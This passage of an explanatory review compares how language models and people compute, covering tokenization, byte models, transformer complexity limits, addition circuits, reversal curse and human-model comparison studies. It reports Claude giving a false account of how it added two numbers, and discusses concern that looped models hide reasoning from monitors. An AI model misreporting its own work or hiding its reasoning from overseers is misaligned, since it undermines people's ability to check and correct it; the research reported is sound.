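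Long numbers allow a better test, since a researcher can change how a number splits into tokens without changing its value. A scheme that takes up to three digits at a time from the left splits 12345 into "123" and "45", which puts the hundreds digit with the thousands. Writing "12,345" keeps the last three digits together. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found in 2024 that adding commas made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much better at addition. The sums were the same, so the grouping of the digits must have caused some of the errors.

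Still, tokens don't completely hide letters from a model. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that it received as single tokens, and it spelled 99.9% of them correctly. GPT-4 had information about the letters, but it had to retrieve them before it could count them.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested this in September 2026 as a preliminary to their study of shopping agents, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They asked six models five questions, such as how many r's are in "raspberry" and how many w's are in the made-up word "waspbewwy". Each model answered each question 100 times with reasoning switched off and 100 times with it on. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. GPT-5.4 got "waspbewwy" wrong all 100 times without reasoning and right all 100 times with it.

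The average hides large differences between companies, which seem to depend on whether a model spells the word out in its visible answer.

| Model | Spelled the word out with reasoning off | Correct with reasoning off | Correct with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 76.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.4% | 32.6% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 67.8% | 74.0% | 100% |
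| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two Claude models nearly always wrote out the letters even with reasoning off, so they gained nothing from switching it on. Each model received the same tokens with reasoning on or off, so tokens alone can't explain the wrong answers. Because of the tokens, a model needs to spell the word first, and a model that skips this step often guesses wrong.

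People also have to go through a word letter by letter. Halimeh and colleagues chose letter counting because the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used it as an example of slow, effortful thinking. Unlike a person, who can look at the letters, a model has to recall them.

### Models that read bytes

If tokens cause mistakes about letters, a model that reads letters directly should make fewer of these mistakes. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. Reading every byte separately takes more computation, because a typical token covers about four characters and the network would have to process a sequence several times as long. Several designs reduce the computation by reading bytes and then combining them into larger pieces inside the network.

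Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta introduced one such design, the Byte Latent Transformer, in December 2024. It starts a new piece wherever the next byte is hard to predict, so it uses more computation on the start of a surprising word than on its predictable ending. The team compared it with a token-based Llama 3 model trained on a similar amount of text. On a set of tasks about spelling and rearranging words, the byte model scored 54.1% and the token model 27.5%. The byte model spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with about 1% for the token model.

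This supports the explanation, with two complications. GPT-4 could spell almost perfectly from tokens, so tokens make spelling harder to learn but not impossible. The byte model was also no better than the token model at inserting a letter into a word. Both succeeded less than 8% of the time, so access to individual letters is evidently not enough for a model to edit them correctly.

H-Net, which Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu presented in 2025, learns where to divide text as it learns everything else, whereas the Byte Latent Transformer relies on a separate small model for this. H-Net handled misspelled and oddly capitalised text better than a comparable token model did. Its advantage was larger for Chinese, computer code and DNA, where the usual ways of dividing text work less well.

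All these models still learn by predicting what comes next in human text. If McCoy and colleagues are right, a byte model that hasn't fully learned a cipher should still tend to answer "own" for "bjy", even though it receives each letter separately. Running their cipher tests on byte and token models trained on the same text would separate the two explanations, because mistakes that only the token models make would come from the tokens, while mistakes that both make would more likely come from prediction.

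### Repairs and workarounds

A byte model that spells correctly no longer has the weakness with letters, at least for spelling. GPT-5.4 still has it, but with reasoning on, it works through more steps and gets the right answer. Human eyes similarly have a blind spot that nobody has repaired, but we rarely notice it because we have two eyes and keep moving them.

Agents can also work around their difficulty with obscure programming languages. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents problems from EsoLang-Bench and let them run code without limit. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four languages. One of these was Whitespace, whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 Whitespace problems, but had solved none when it couldn't run code.

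For Brainfuck, the two best agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, but it failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, Opus went from solving 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29.

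The workaround of using generators looks quite human, since a good human programmer would probably do the same. Knowing about it wasn't enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice to use generators. A small library of ready-made Python parts raised its score to 64.

Copying is a more stubborn weakness. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat strings of zeros and ones exactly. All three failed on many strings that were well within the length they can handle, and their accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. The models did worse on strings that repeated themselves more regularly, even though such strings are easier to predict, so low output probability doesn't seem to be the problem.

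Wen and colleagues think the models track their position by looking for an earlier spot where the last few characters were the same. That works for prose, where the same run of words rarely occurs twice, but a repetitive string has many such spots, and the model can match the wrong one. Medieval scribes made a similar mistake when a phrase appeared twice on a page. They looked up from their copy, found the wrong occurrence, and left out everything in between.

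The suspected cause of this weakness is the way transformers mark the position of each token, which makes it easy to find a token a fixed distance back but harder to find one whose distance depends on the length of the string. Wen and colleagues tried marking each token with a row and a column instead, so that a copy on a new line sits directly beneath the original. Tiny models with this design, trained only to copy, perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those they were trained on. Language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters also copied better with this design and answered common-sense questions about as well as before. But training an existing 8-billion-parameter model on copying did not fix the weakness.

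These experiments suggest that it is easier to make a model match people's abilities than to make it work the way people do. An agent that copies a file with a command, or counts letters by spelling the word first, can match a person's score while its network stays unchanged. That may satisfy customers, which would give developers less reason to change the network. The experiments do not show that any of these weaknesses is unavoidable in every system that predicts tokens, though proofs about what a transformer of fixed depth can compute might.

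Repairs may also take less training than expected, since an existing model can be converted to read bytes without repeating pretraining. In December 2025, Benjamin Minixhofer and colleagues described Bolmo, a pair of byte models they made by converting trained Olmo models. The conversion used less than 1% of the text that pretraining normally uses, and Bolmo was better than the originals at tasks involving individual characters.

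## How transformers compute: proofs and circuit studies

More training won't remove a weakness that follows from the transformer's design. Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the time, memory or hardware they require, can show that some weaknesses do follow from the design. In circuit studies, researchers trace a calculation through a trained model to see what it does within those limits.

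### How a transformer differs from a brain

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does as much work to write "the" as to write the answer to a hard sum. A person can keep working on a problem for as long as they choose, because the brain's areas send signals back as well as forward. The contrast is smaller for quick judgements. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that neurons are slow, so someone who recognises a face in half a second can have used only about a hundred steps in a row.

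A transformer also keeps a separate record of every token in its context window, the text it is given. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, earlier recurrent networks had to compress all the preceding text into one vector of fixed size, so late in a novel they would have overwritten much of the beginning. Human readers are more like those older networks, since they remember the plot and forget the wording. But a model can have exact records and still use them badly, like the models that failed to copy strings of zeros and ones.

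The third difference, which Sutton and Javed stressed, is that a model's parameters don't change while people use it. Fellous and colleagues count only two time scales in a language model, pretraining and use, whereas animals learn over many, from the seconds it takes to stop noticing a smell to the years it takes to learn a trade.

### What one pass can't do

Mathematicians have had the most success proving things about transformers' fixed number of layers. Suppose 1,000 people have voted and we want to know whether Anna has a majority. The ballots can be read separately and at the same time, and then only the total matters. Now suppose someone rearranges five cups 1,000 times and asks where each one ended up. The order of the moves matters, and the obvious method is to follow them one by one.

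Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) builds on earlier proofs, some of them their own, that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, though longer inputs may need wider layers. Anna's election needs a single majority gate. Nobody has found a circuit with a fixed number of layers for the cups, and most complexity theorists believe none exists. They believe the same about working out whether a driver can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets.

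That belief is a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The proofs also concern inputs of every length. For any particular number of cup moves, a transformer with enough layers could do the task in one pass. The conjectured limit applies when the list gets longer and the number of layers stays the same.

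### What writing the steps restores

Merrill and Sabharwal then asked how much it helps a model to write intermediate tokens before it answers. The benefit depends on how fast the number of these tokens grows with the input length, $n$.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Little more, and probably still not the one-way streets |
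| In proportion to $n$ | Follow anything with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof of these gains, each token the transformer writes stands for one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, so it uses its exact record of the text as memory. It adds up the machine's past moves to find the current position on the tape, then finds the machine's last visit to that position and reads off what the machine wrote there.

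He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this on what amounts to the cup problem. Each move was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Small transformers that wrote down the arrangement after every move were right every time, even after 128 moves. When they replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained to answer without writing the steps could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

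Larger models also depended on their written steps. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 62% of four-move cases and 29% of eight-move cases when given the same problem in words. Without its chain of thought, it never solved more than 3%. On competition mathematics, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because one of them usually already contained the answer.

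He and colleagues prove that erasing the chain returns any transformer to the limit of a single pass, no matter how developers trained it. This is the closest result in the subject to a necessary difference between machine and human cognition, but it applies only to models that can write nothing or only a fixed amount. For the cups, it also depends on the same unproved conjecture about TC⁰.

Writing restores the sort of thinking people do with a pencil or by counting under their breath. It takes a lot of computation, since every token requires another pass through the whole network, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect a polynomial number of passes through a large model to be impractical. It also passes along little information at each step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits from the end of one pass to the start of the next. A person can keep thinking without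 writing or speaking, although few people could follow 128 moves of five cups without paper either.

The theorems show what some transformer could do, not what training will produce. He and colleagues included a task that a transformer can in principle solve in one pass at any length. Without a chain of thought, their small models still got only a quarter of the long cases right, because training never found the solution.

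### How models add 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 when it had to answer immediately. They found two parallel paths. One used approximate values, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits and was in effect a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

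This method doesn't carry a one. It works as long as the estimate is within five of the true sum. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been ten too low.

The part of the network that added 6 and 9 was also active in quite different texts. In one, the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of sums, and used it even in texts that contained no explicit arithmetic problem.

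Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models, with six to eight billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77% and 98% right. Inside them, each number lay on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

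Here $a$ is the number, the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix that places the helix among the model's thousands of dimensions. Each period can be pictured as a dial that makes a full turn in that many units. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each dial. For 36 + 59, the angles would be as follows.

| Full turn every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less whole turns | What it tells about the sum |
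|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, if it is below 100 |

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model an addition problem, replaced its internal activity for the first number with the helix for a different number, and measured how far this moved the model towards the answer for the new number. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, inserting the helix had about 86% of the effect of inserting the model's real activity for that number. They couldn't determine exactly how the model turns two helices into a third, but they suspect it uses the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum.

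Language models probably don't all add in the same way. Some small transformers use a different method, nicknamed "Pizza", and the evidence for the dials was weaker in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models. A model that receives each digit as a separate token also needs extra steps to combine them.

Using trigonometry for simple addition is less strange than it sounds, because decimal digits have a similar structure. The wheels in a car's mileage counter also turn at fixed intervals, such as once every 10 or every 100 miles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that decimal digits are themselves a helix of this kind. They suggest that models use dials because small errors then do less damage, which is also why people use digits instead of slide rules.

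People don't always add by the school method either. Most adults remember the single-digit sums, and many would do 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking off one. They can also estimate without calculating. In 1991 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who accepted that 2 + 2 = 5 but easily rejected 2 + 2 = 9. He had lost exact arithmetic but kept a sense of rough size, so the two must be at least partly separate in the brain. People therefore have both of the abilities that Claude combines, estimating and recalling memorised sums. Claude seems unusual in using the estimate to supply the tens digit, not just to check the answer.

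### A wrong account of the method

When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had used the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and then adding the tens. Their trace showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. They think the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but learned to do them through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate. That training didn't require the explanation to match the calculation.

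People do this as well. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right. The shoppers praised its quality, and when asked whether its position had mattered, nearly all of them denied it. A 1998 study by Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern is closer to Claude's case. They gave eight-year-olds problems like 18 + 24 − 24, which can be solved without calculating. Most of the children began answering too fast to have done the sums, while still reporting that they had added and subtracted.

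Those are quick answers, though. Someone who actually carries the one can usually report it, because they were just thinking about it. Claude had to answer in a single pass, with no written steps to look back at, so the fair comparison is with a person's snap judgement, and there the false report looks rather human. It would be odder if a model wrote out a long addition step by step and then gave a false account of it.

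A more recent Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), suggests why a model might be unable to report some of its own processing. Global workspace theory holds that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest runs automatically. According to Bownds's summary in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the team measured which concepts inside a model were ready to affect what it would say, and found a limited set with properties like those of the human workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), say this set lies in a band of intermediate layers.

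It would be unsurprising if the addition paths lay outside this set, just as we can't report how our eyes work. The 2025 trace can't confirm that, since it predates the method and followed only one sum. But a system that could report only some of what happens inside it would resemble people in that respect, even if the processing it couldn't report were quite unlike ours.

### The reversal curse

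In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues found what seemed to be a much stranger failure. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time, but when given the parent it could name the celebrity child 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. A model that had learned this sentence, with his name before the title, was no better at naming the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* than if it had never seen the sentence.

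This failure, known as the reversal curse, concerned memory rather than elementary logic, since models could easily reverse the sentence about Hawthorne when it was in the prompt. People also find some things harder to recall in reverse, such as the alphabet, but someone who has learned who composed a piece can normally still remember it when the question starts with the piece.

The reversal curse depends on how developers train models. In 2024 a team at Meta largely removed it by also training on reversed text. In 2025 a model called LLaDA, which fills in missing words in any order instead of always predicting the next one, beat GPT-4o at completing Chinese poems backwards. LLaDA is also a transformer, so the main cause must be left-to-right prediction. A model trained in the usual way may still fail to reverse a fact that appeared only once in its training data. This is harder to notice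 in larger models because their training data contains most well-known facts in both orders, and a model that reasons before answering can go through likely candidates until it recognises the right one.

### Designs that think without words

Several newer designs give a transformer more steps of computation without making it generate more text. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly. *LoopCD* (2026) describes a model called Huginn, which has two ordinary layers, a block of four that it runs 32 times, and two final layers. Huginn stores $2 + 4 + 2 = 8$ layers but runs $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$. In *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026), users can increase the number of loops to apply more computation to a problem.

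Another approach keeps the chain of steps but doesn't put them into words. A design called Coconut feeds the network's final vector back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, trained a model to develop such steps by giving it gradually harder problems and grading only its answers. The model learned to add long numbers this way, and matched or beat earlier methods that had needed examples of the steps.

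According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer can in theory do any deterministic calculation that a chain of thought can do, in the same number of rounds. But the number of rounds has to grow with the problem. A fixed number of loops is equivalent to a taller stack of layers, as He and colleagues point out, so Huginn at 32 loops is still subject to the limit on a single pass.

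Most looped language models released by research groups are small, with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be the important exception. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, cites a report in *The Information* that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. The report alarmed safety researchers, because a model that does more of its reasoning internally leaves less for people to read. Pachocki didn't deny the report, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

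That is probably reassuring for long problems, since Astra would still have to write most of its reasoning down. But in He and colleagues' experiment, doubling the layers let a model follow nearly four times as many cup moves. Those models were tiny and did nothing else, so the figure may not carry over, but a factor of two isn't obviously small.

*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzles and generalisation, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attributing this gain to looping would require comparing the same model with and without it.

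These designs bring machines nearer to the brain in how the computation is arranged. The brain is full of feedback connections, people spend longer on harder problems, and much human thought isn't verbal. Fellous and colleagues stress that language expresses thought but isn't the same thing. But a wordless vector needn't resemble anything in a human mind, whereas a written chain of thought consists of human words in a more or less human order. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) describes how these vectors change from loop to loop as largely unexplored. A looped model may therefore be organized more like a brain while its intermediate thoughts become less like ours. Looping also doesn't remove the other two differences, since the model still has exact access to its text and its parameters still don't change in use.

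### When the answers agree

Claude and a schoolchild both get the answer 95. In Marr's terms, they solve the same problem using different procedures and different hardware. How much should the difference in procedure count?

People also use different procedures from one another. Some expert abacus users do mental arithmetic by imagining the beads, and can add long columns faster than most people can read them. This is very different from carrying the one, yet nobody thinks they have alien minds. A difference in procedure for one task is therefore weak evidence for the alien-minds thesis, even when it is as well documented as Claude's.

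A difference in procedure matters more if it leads to different mistakes, but different procedures can also produce the same mistake. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, and so would a model whose estimate slipped to 89. Researchers can tell the two apart with sums that need no carrying, such as 31 + 54. The child can't forget to carry there, but the model's estimate can still slip, which would again put the answer off by ten. To find out whether a model and a person think alike, researchers need pairs of tasks like these, on which the two procedures should fail in different places.

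## Studies that give people and models the same tasks

Psychologists who study babies and animals have designed tests like these for over a century, because their subjects can't explain how they reach an answer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, urged AI researchers to borrow their methods in *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”* (2025), a lecture at the NeurIPS conference. She thinks a high score on a test made for people is weak evidence about a model until someone has ruled out other ways the model could have got it.

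### What a horse and some wooden puppets can teach

*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's written version of the lecture, retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Experts declared his abilities genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression and stopping when he saw them.

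In another example, from 2007, babies watched a wooden circle try to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up and a square pushed it down, and nearly all the babies then reached for the helpful triangle. In 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced when it got to the top, but never in the scenes with the square. When they moved the bounce to the square's scenes, the babies preferred the square. The dispute continued until 2024, when a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely argue through experiments like these.

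Tests of models need similar controls. A published test may have been in a model's training data, so researchers write new questions. Keller and Eisenmann describe how GPT-4 matched or beat people on published tests of understanding other minds, but scored about ten percentage points below people on a set written from scratch.

Researchers can also change a puzzle in ways that shouldn't matter. In one kind of letter puzzle, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to work out what "pqrs" should change to. GPT-3 had done well on such puzzles in a study by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, so Martha Lewis and Mitchell invented alphabets with the letters in a different order, or with symbols instead of letters. People solved the new versions about as well as the old ones, but GPT models did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models were having trouble counting along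 an unfamiliar alphabet. GPT-4 did about as well as people once it could write and run code.

That reply depends on the distinction between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they actually do in a given test. A young baby who doesn't look for a hidden toy may know that it still exists but be unable to coordinate the search. A fair test of a model has to allow for the same gap, though a critic can reasonably ask how much help a model may have before its success reflects the help rather than its own competence.

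### The right answer for an odd reason

Two solvers can get the same score in different ways. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mitchell's group, used 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve simple ideas such as inside and outside. When OpenAI's o3 could run code, it produced the correct grid for 76% of the puzzles, while people did so for 73%.

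The solvers also had to state the rule. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples through a pattern the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by their code numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to be right.

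Claude could do this because the models received the grids as numbers, with each digit standing for a colour. People saw the colours, which have no such order. Nobody has tried giving people the numbers, and some of them might start sorting too. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of these were unintended, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than the reported one.

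When o3 saw the puzzles as images instead of numbers, it got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. In some cases it seems to have understood the puzzle but given the wrong answer, for instance because it misjudged the grid's size. The scores therefore overstated o3's similarity to people when the puzzles were given as numbers and understated it when they were given as images.

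Someone who has grasped a rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the open models they tested got 63% of the grids right, but even the best model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with a 63% score would solve all ten for about 63% of the puzzles if it always got either all or none of a puzzle's grids right, and for about 1% if it had the same independent chance of success on every grid. The models evidently had many rules that worked only on some grids, or applied good rules inconsistently. The study didn't test people on these puzzles or include the strongest models.

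### Believing the conclusion

Some experiments find that models make very human mistakes. One is what psychologists call a content effect, in which people are much more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. For example, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises in "All dogs have lungs, and some animals with lungs are pets, so some dogs are pets", but the argument sounds fine because the conclusion is true. Replacing "pets" with "whales" makes the flaw easier to see.

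In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested five language models on new reasoning problems and later gave the same problems to 625 people in Britain. People and all five models judged arguments more accurately when logic and belief agreed. Arguments that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models, and the models were less confident about arguments that took people longer to judge.

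The researchers also gave people and models the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose which two to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. People do better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age. In this experiment, the people who took longest over the task showed this pattern, and the models broadly did too.

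Yet people and models differed in their wrong answers. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions. The models made that mistake less often, but were more likely to pick a card like the F, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the models' errors depended partly on the scoring method, and that people clicked on one card at a time while the models had to give both at once.

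The models may resemble people here because they copied bad reasoning from human text, or because they found the same shortcut themselves. Most of what people write is believable, so a reader who relies on plausibility will usually be right. If the models found the shortcut themselves, two very different learners have converged because their problems were alike. Training models on text with the bad reasoning removed would help to decide between these explanations.

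Later tests cited in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) also found the effect in various rules of inference about "if", "and" and "or". But it seems to shrink as models improve. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 160 arguments to 14 models and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. The gap was under two percentage points in the best models and as wide as 46.9 points in weak ones.

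Half of those arguments used made-up words, and Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions about "zimons" and "glorps" as unbelievable, even though people have no prior beliefs about them, which makes the results harder to interpret. Still, if the pattern holds, models resembled people only at an earlier stage of development, and the newest ones differ from us here because they are more logical.

### Which of these is the odd one out?

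Psychologists can study concepts by asking which of three things doesn't belong. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had given this task to two AI models, using 1,854 everyday objects. They collected 4.7 million choices from a version of ChatGPT, which read the objects' names and descriptions, and as many from a Gemini model, which saw pictures. They compared these with millions of choices people had made about the same objects.

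The objects form over a billion possible trios, so the team fitted a formula that could fill in the rest. It gives each object a position on 66 scales. The closer the match between A and B on these scales, the higher their similarity $s_{AB}$, and the chance that someone will pair them and reject C is

$$p = \frac{e^{s_{AB}}}{e^{s_{AB}}+e^{s_{AC}}+e^{s_{BC}}}$$

For example, if cat and dog had a similarity of 3, dog and hammer 1, and cat and hammer 0.5, the hammer would be the odd one out 82% of the time. Du and colleagues derived the scales from the models' choices instead of setting them in advance. Most of the scales were easy to name, such as whether something is an animal or food, and many resembled the human ones. The main difference was that people also paid attention to how things look, while the models relied more on their category.

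This is good evidence that models and people divide up ordinary objects in similar ways, at least when they answer questions. It can't show whether the networks store the objects alike, which researchers study by comparing their internal activity. A cat, a dog and a hammer are also an easy case. People and models might agree about nearly all such trios and still disagree about harder questions, such as whether a virus is alive.

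Chen Shani, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues found a larger difference in 2025. They started from the idea that categories are a compromise. Calling everything a "thing" is simple but uninformative, and giving every sparrow its own name is informative but hopeless. They scored a set of categories with

$$L = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is, $D$ measures how much the members of a category differ, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. A lower score is better. Suppose there are eight animals and $\beta$ is 1. Putting them all in one group takes 0 bits, two groups of four take 1 bit, and eight groups of one take 3. If the values of $D$ are 4, 1 and 0, the totals are 4, 2 and 3, and two groups win.

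The human data came from classic experiments of the 1970s and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. Models recovered the broad categories far better than chance, but they were poor at judging how typical an item is of its category, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' categories were also more efficient than people's, as measured by the formula. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep details that may help them deal with new situations.

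This score alone is not enough to judge either set of categories better, because people use categories for much more than compressing information.

The comparison also favours the models, because the researchers formed the models' groups with an algorithm that looks for tight clusters, and tightness accounts for much of the formula's score. The people had never tried to form tight clusters. The early results also used the models' vectors for single words, before the network's layers had processed them.

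### People are bad at predicting the next word

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues gave people the task that language models learn in pretraining, which is to predict the next token. Sixty people read text from the web and made more than 18,000 guesses. They were right a little under 30% of the time, while GPT-3 got 49% on the same text. A model with 125 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, also did better than nearly everyone. People again did worse than small models in another experiment, which measured how much probability they gave to the right token.

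The result rules out one simple reason to expect models to think like us, that they learned to do something we already do well. A model that predicts a writer's next word better than other writers can must be using regularities that people don't notice or can't use. People could probably improve with practice, though, and an ordinary reader has no reason to care whether the next word is "large" or "big".

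People do predict words in a looser sense, since they read unexpected ones more slowly. The less probability a language model gives a word, the longer people tend to spend on it. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that quite small models predict reading times best. As with belief and logic, the better models are less like people. Larger models predict the text more accurately but reading times less accurately, partly because they give fairly high probability to rare names that make a person pause.

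### Centaur and its critics

If models don't behave like people by default, more training may bring them closer. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote them out in ordinary language. They then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

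The researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices weren't in its training data. The typical probability it gave to the choice a person made was about 64%, compared with 57% for models that psychologists built for the particular experiments and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with flying carpets.

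Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues praise the collection of experiments but not the conclusions. They point out that Centaur can repeat a string of 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. A system that can do this almost certainly doesn't remember the way we do, however well it predicts our choices. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) likewise objects to treating prediction as explanation.

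*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* makes a different objection, that Centaur still predicts well when crucial information about the task is missing. It can do this by using people's past choices, because people tend to repeat them. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, and one can guess that without knowing what the buttons do. Changing spaceships to carpets doesn't rule out this shortcut, since people's habits stay the same.

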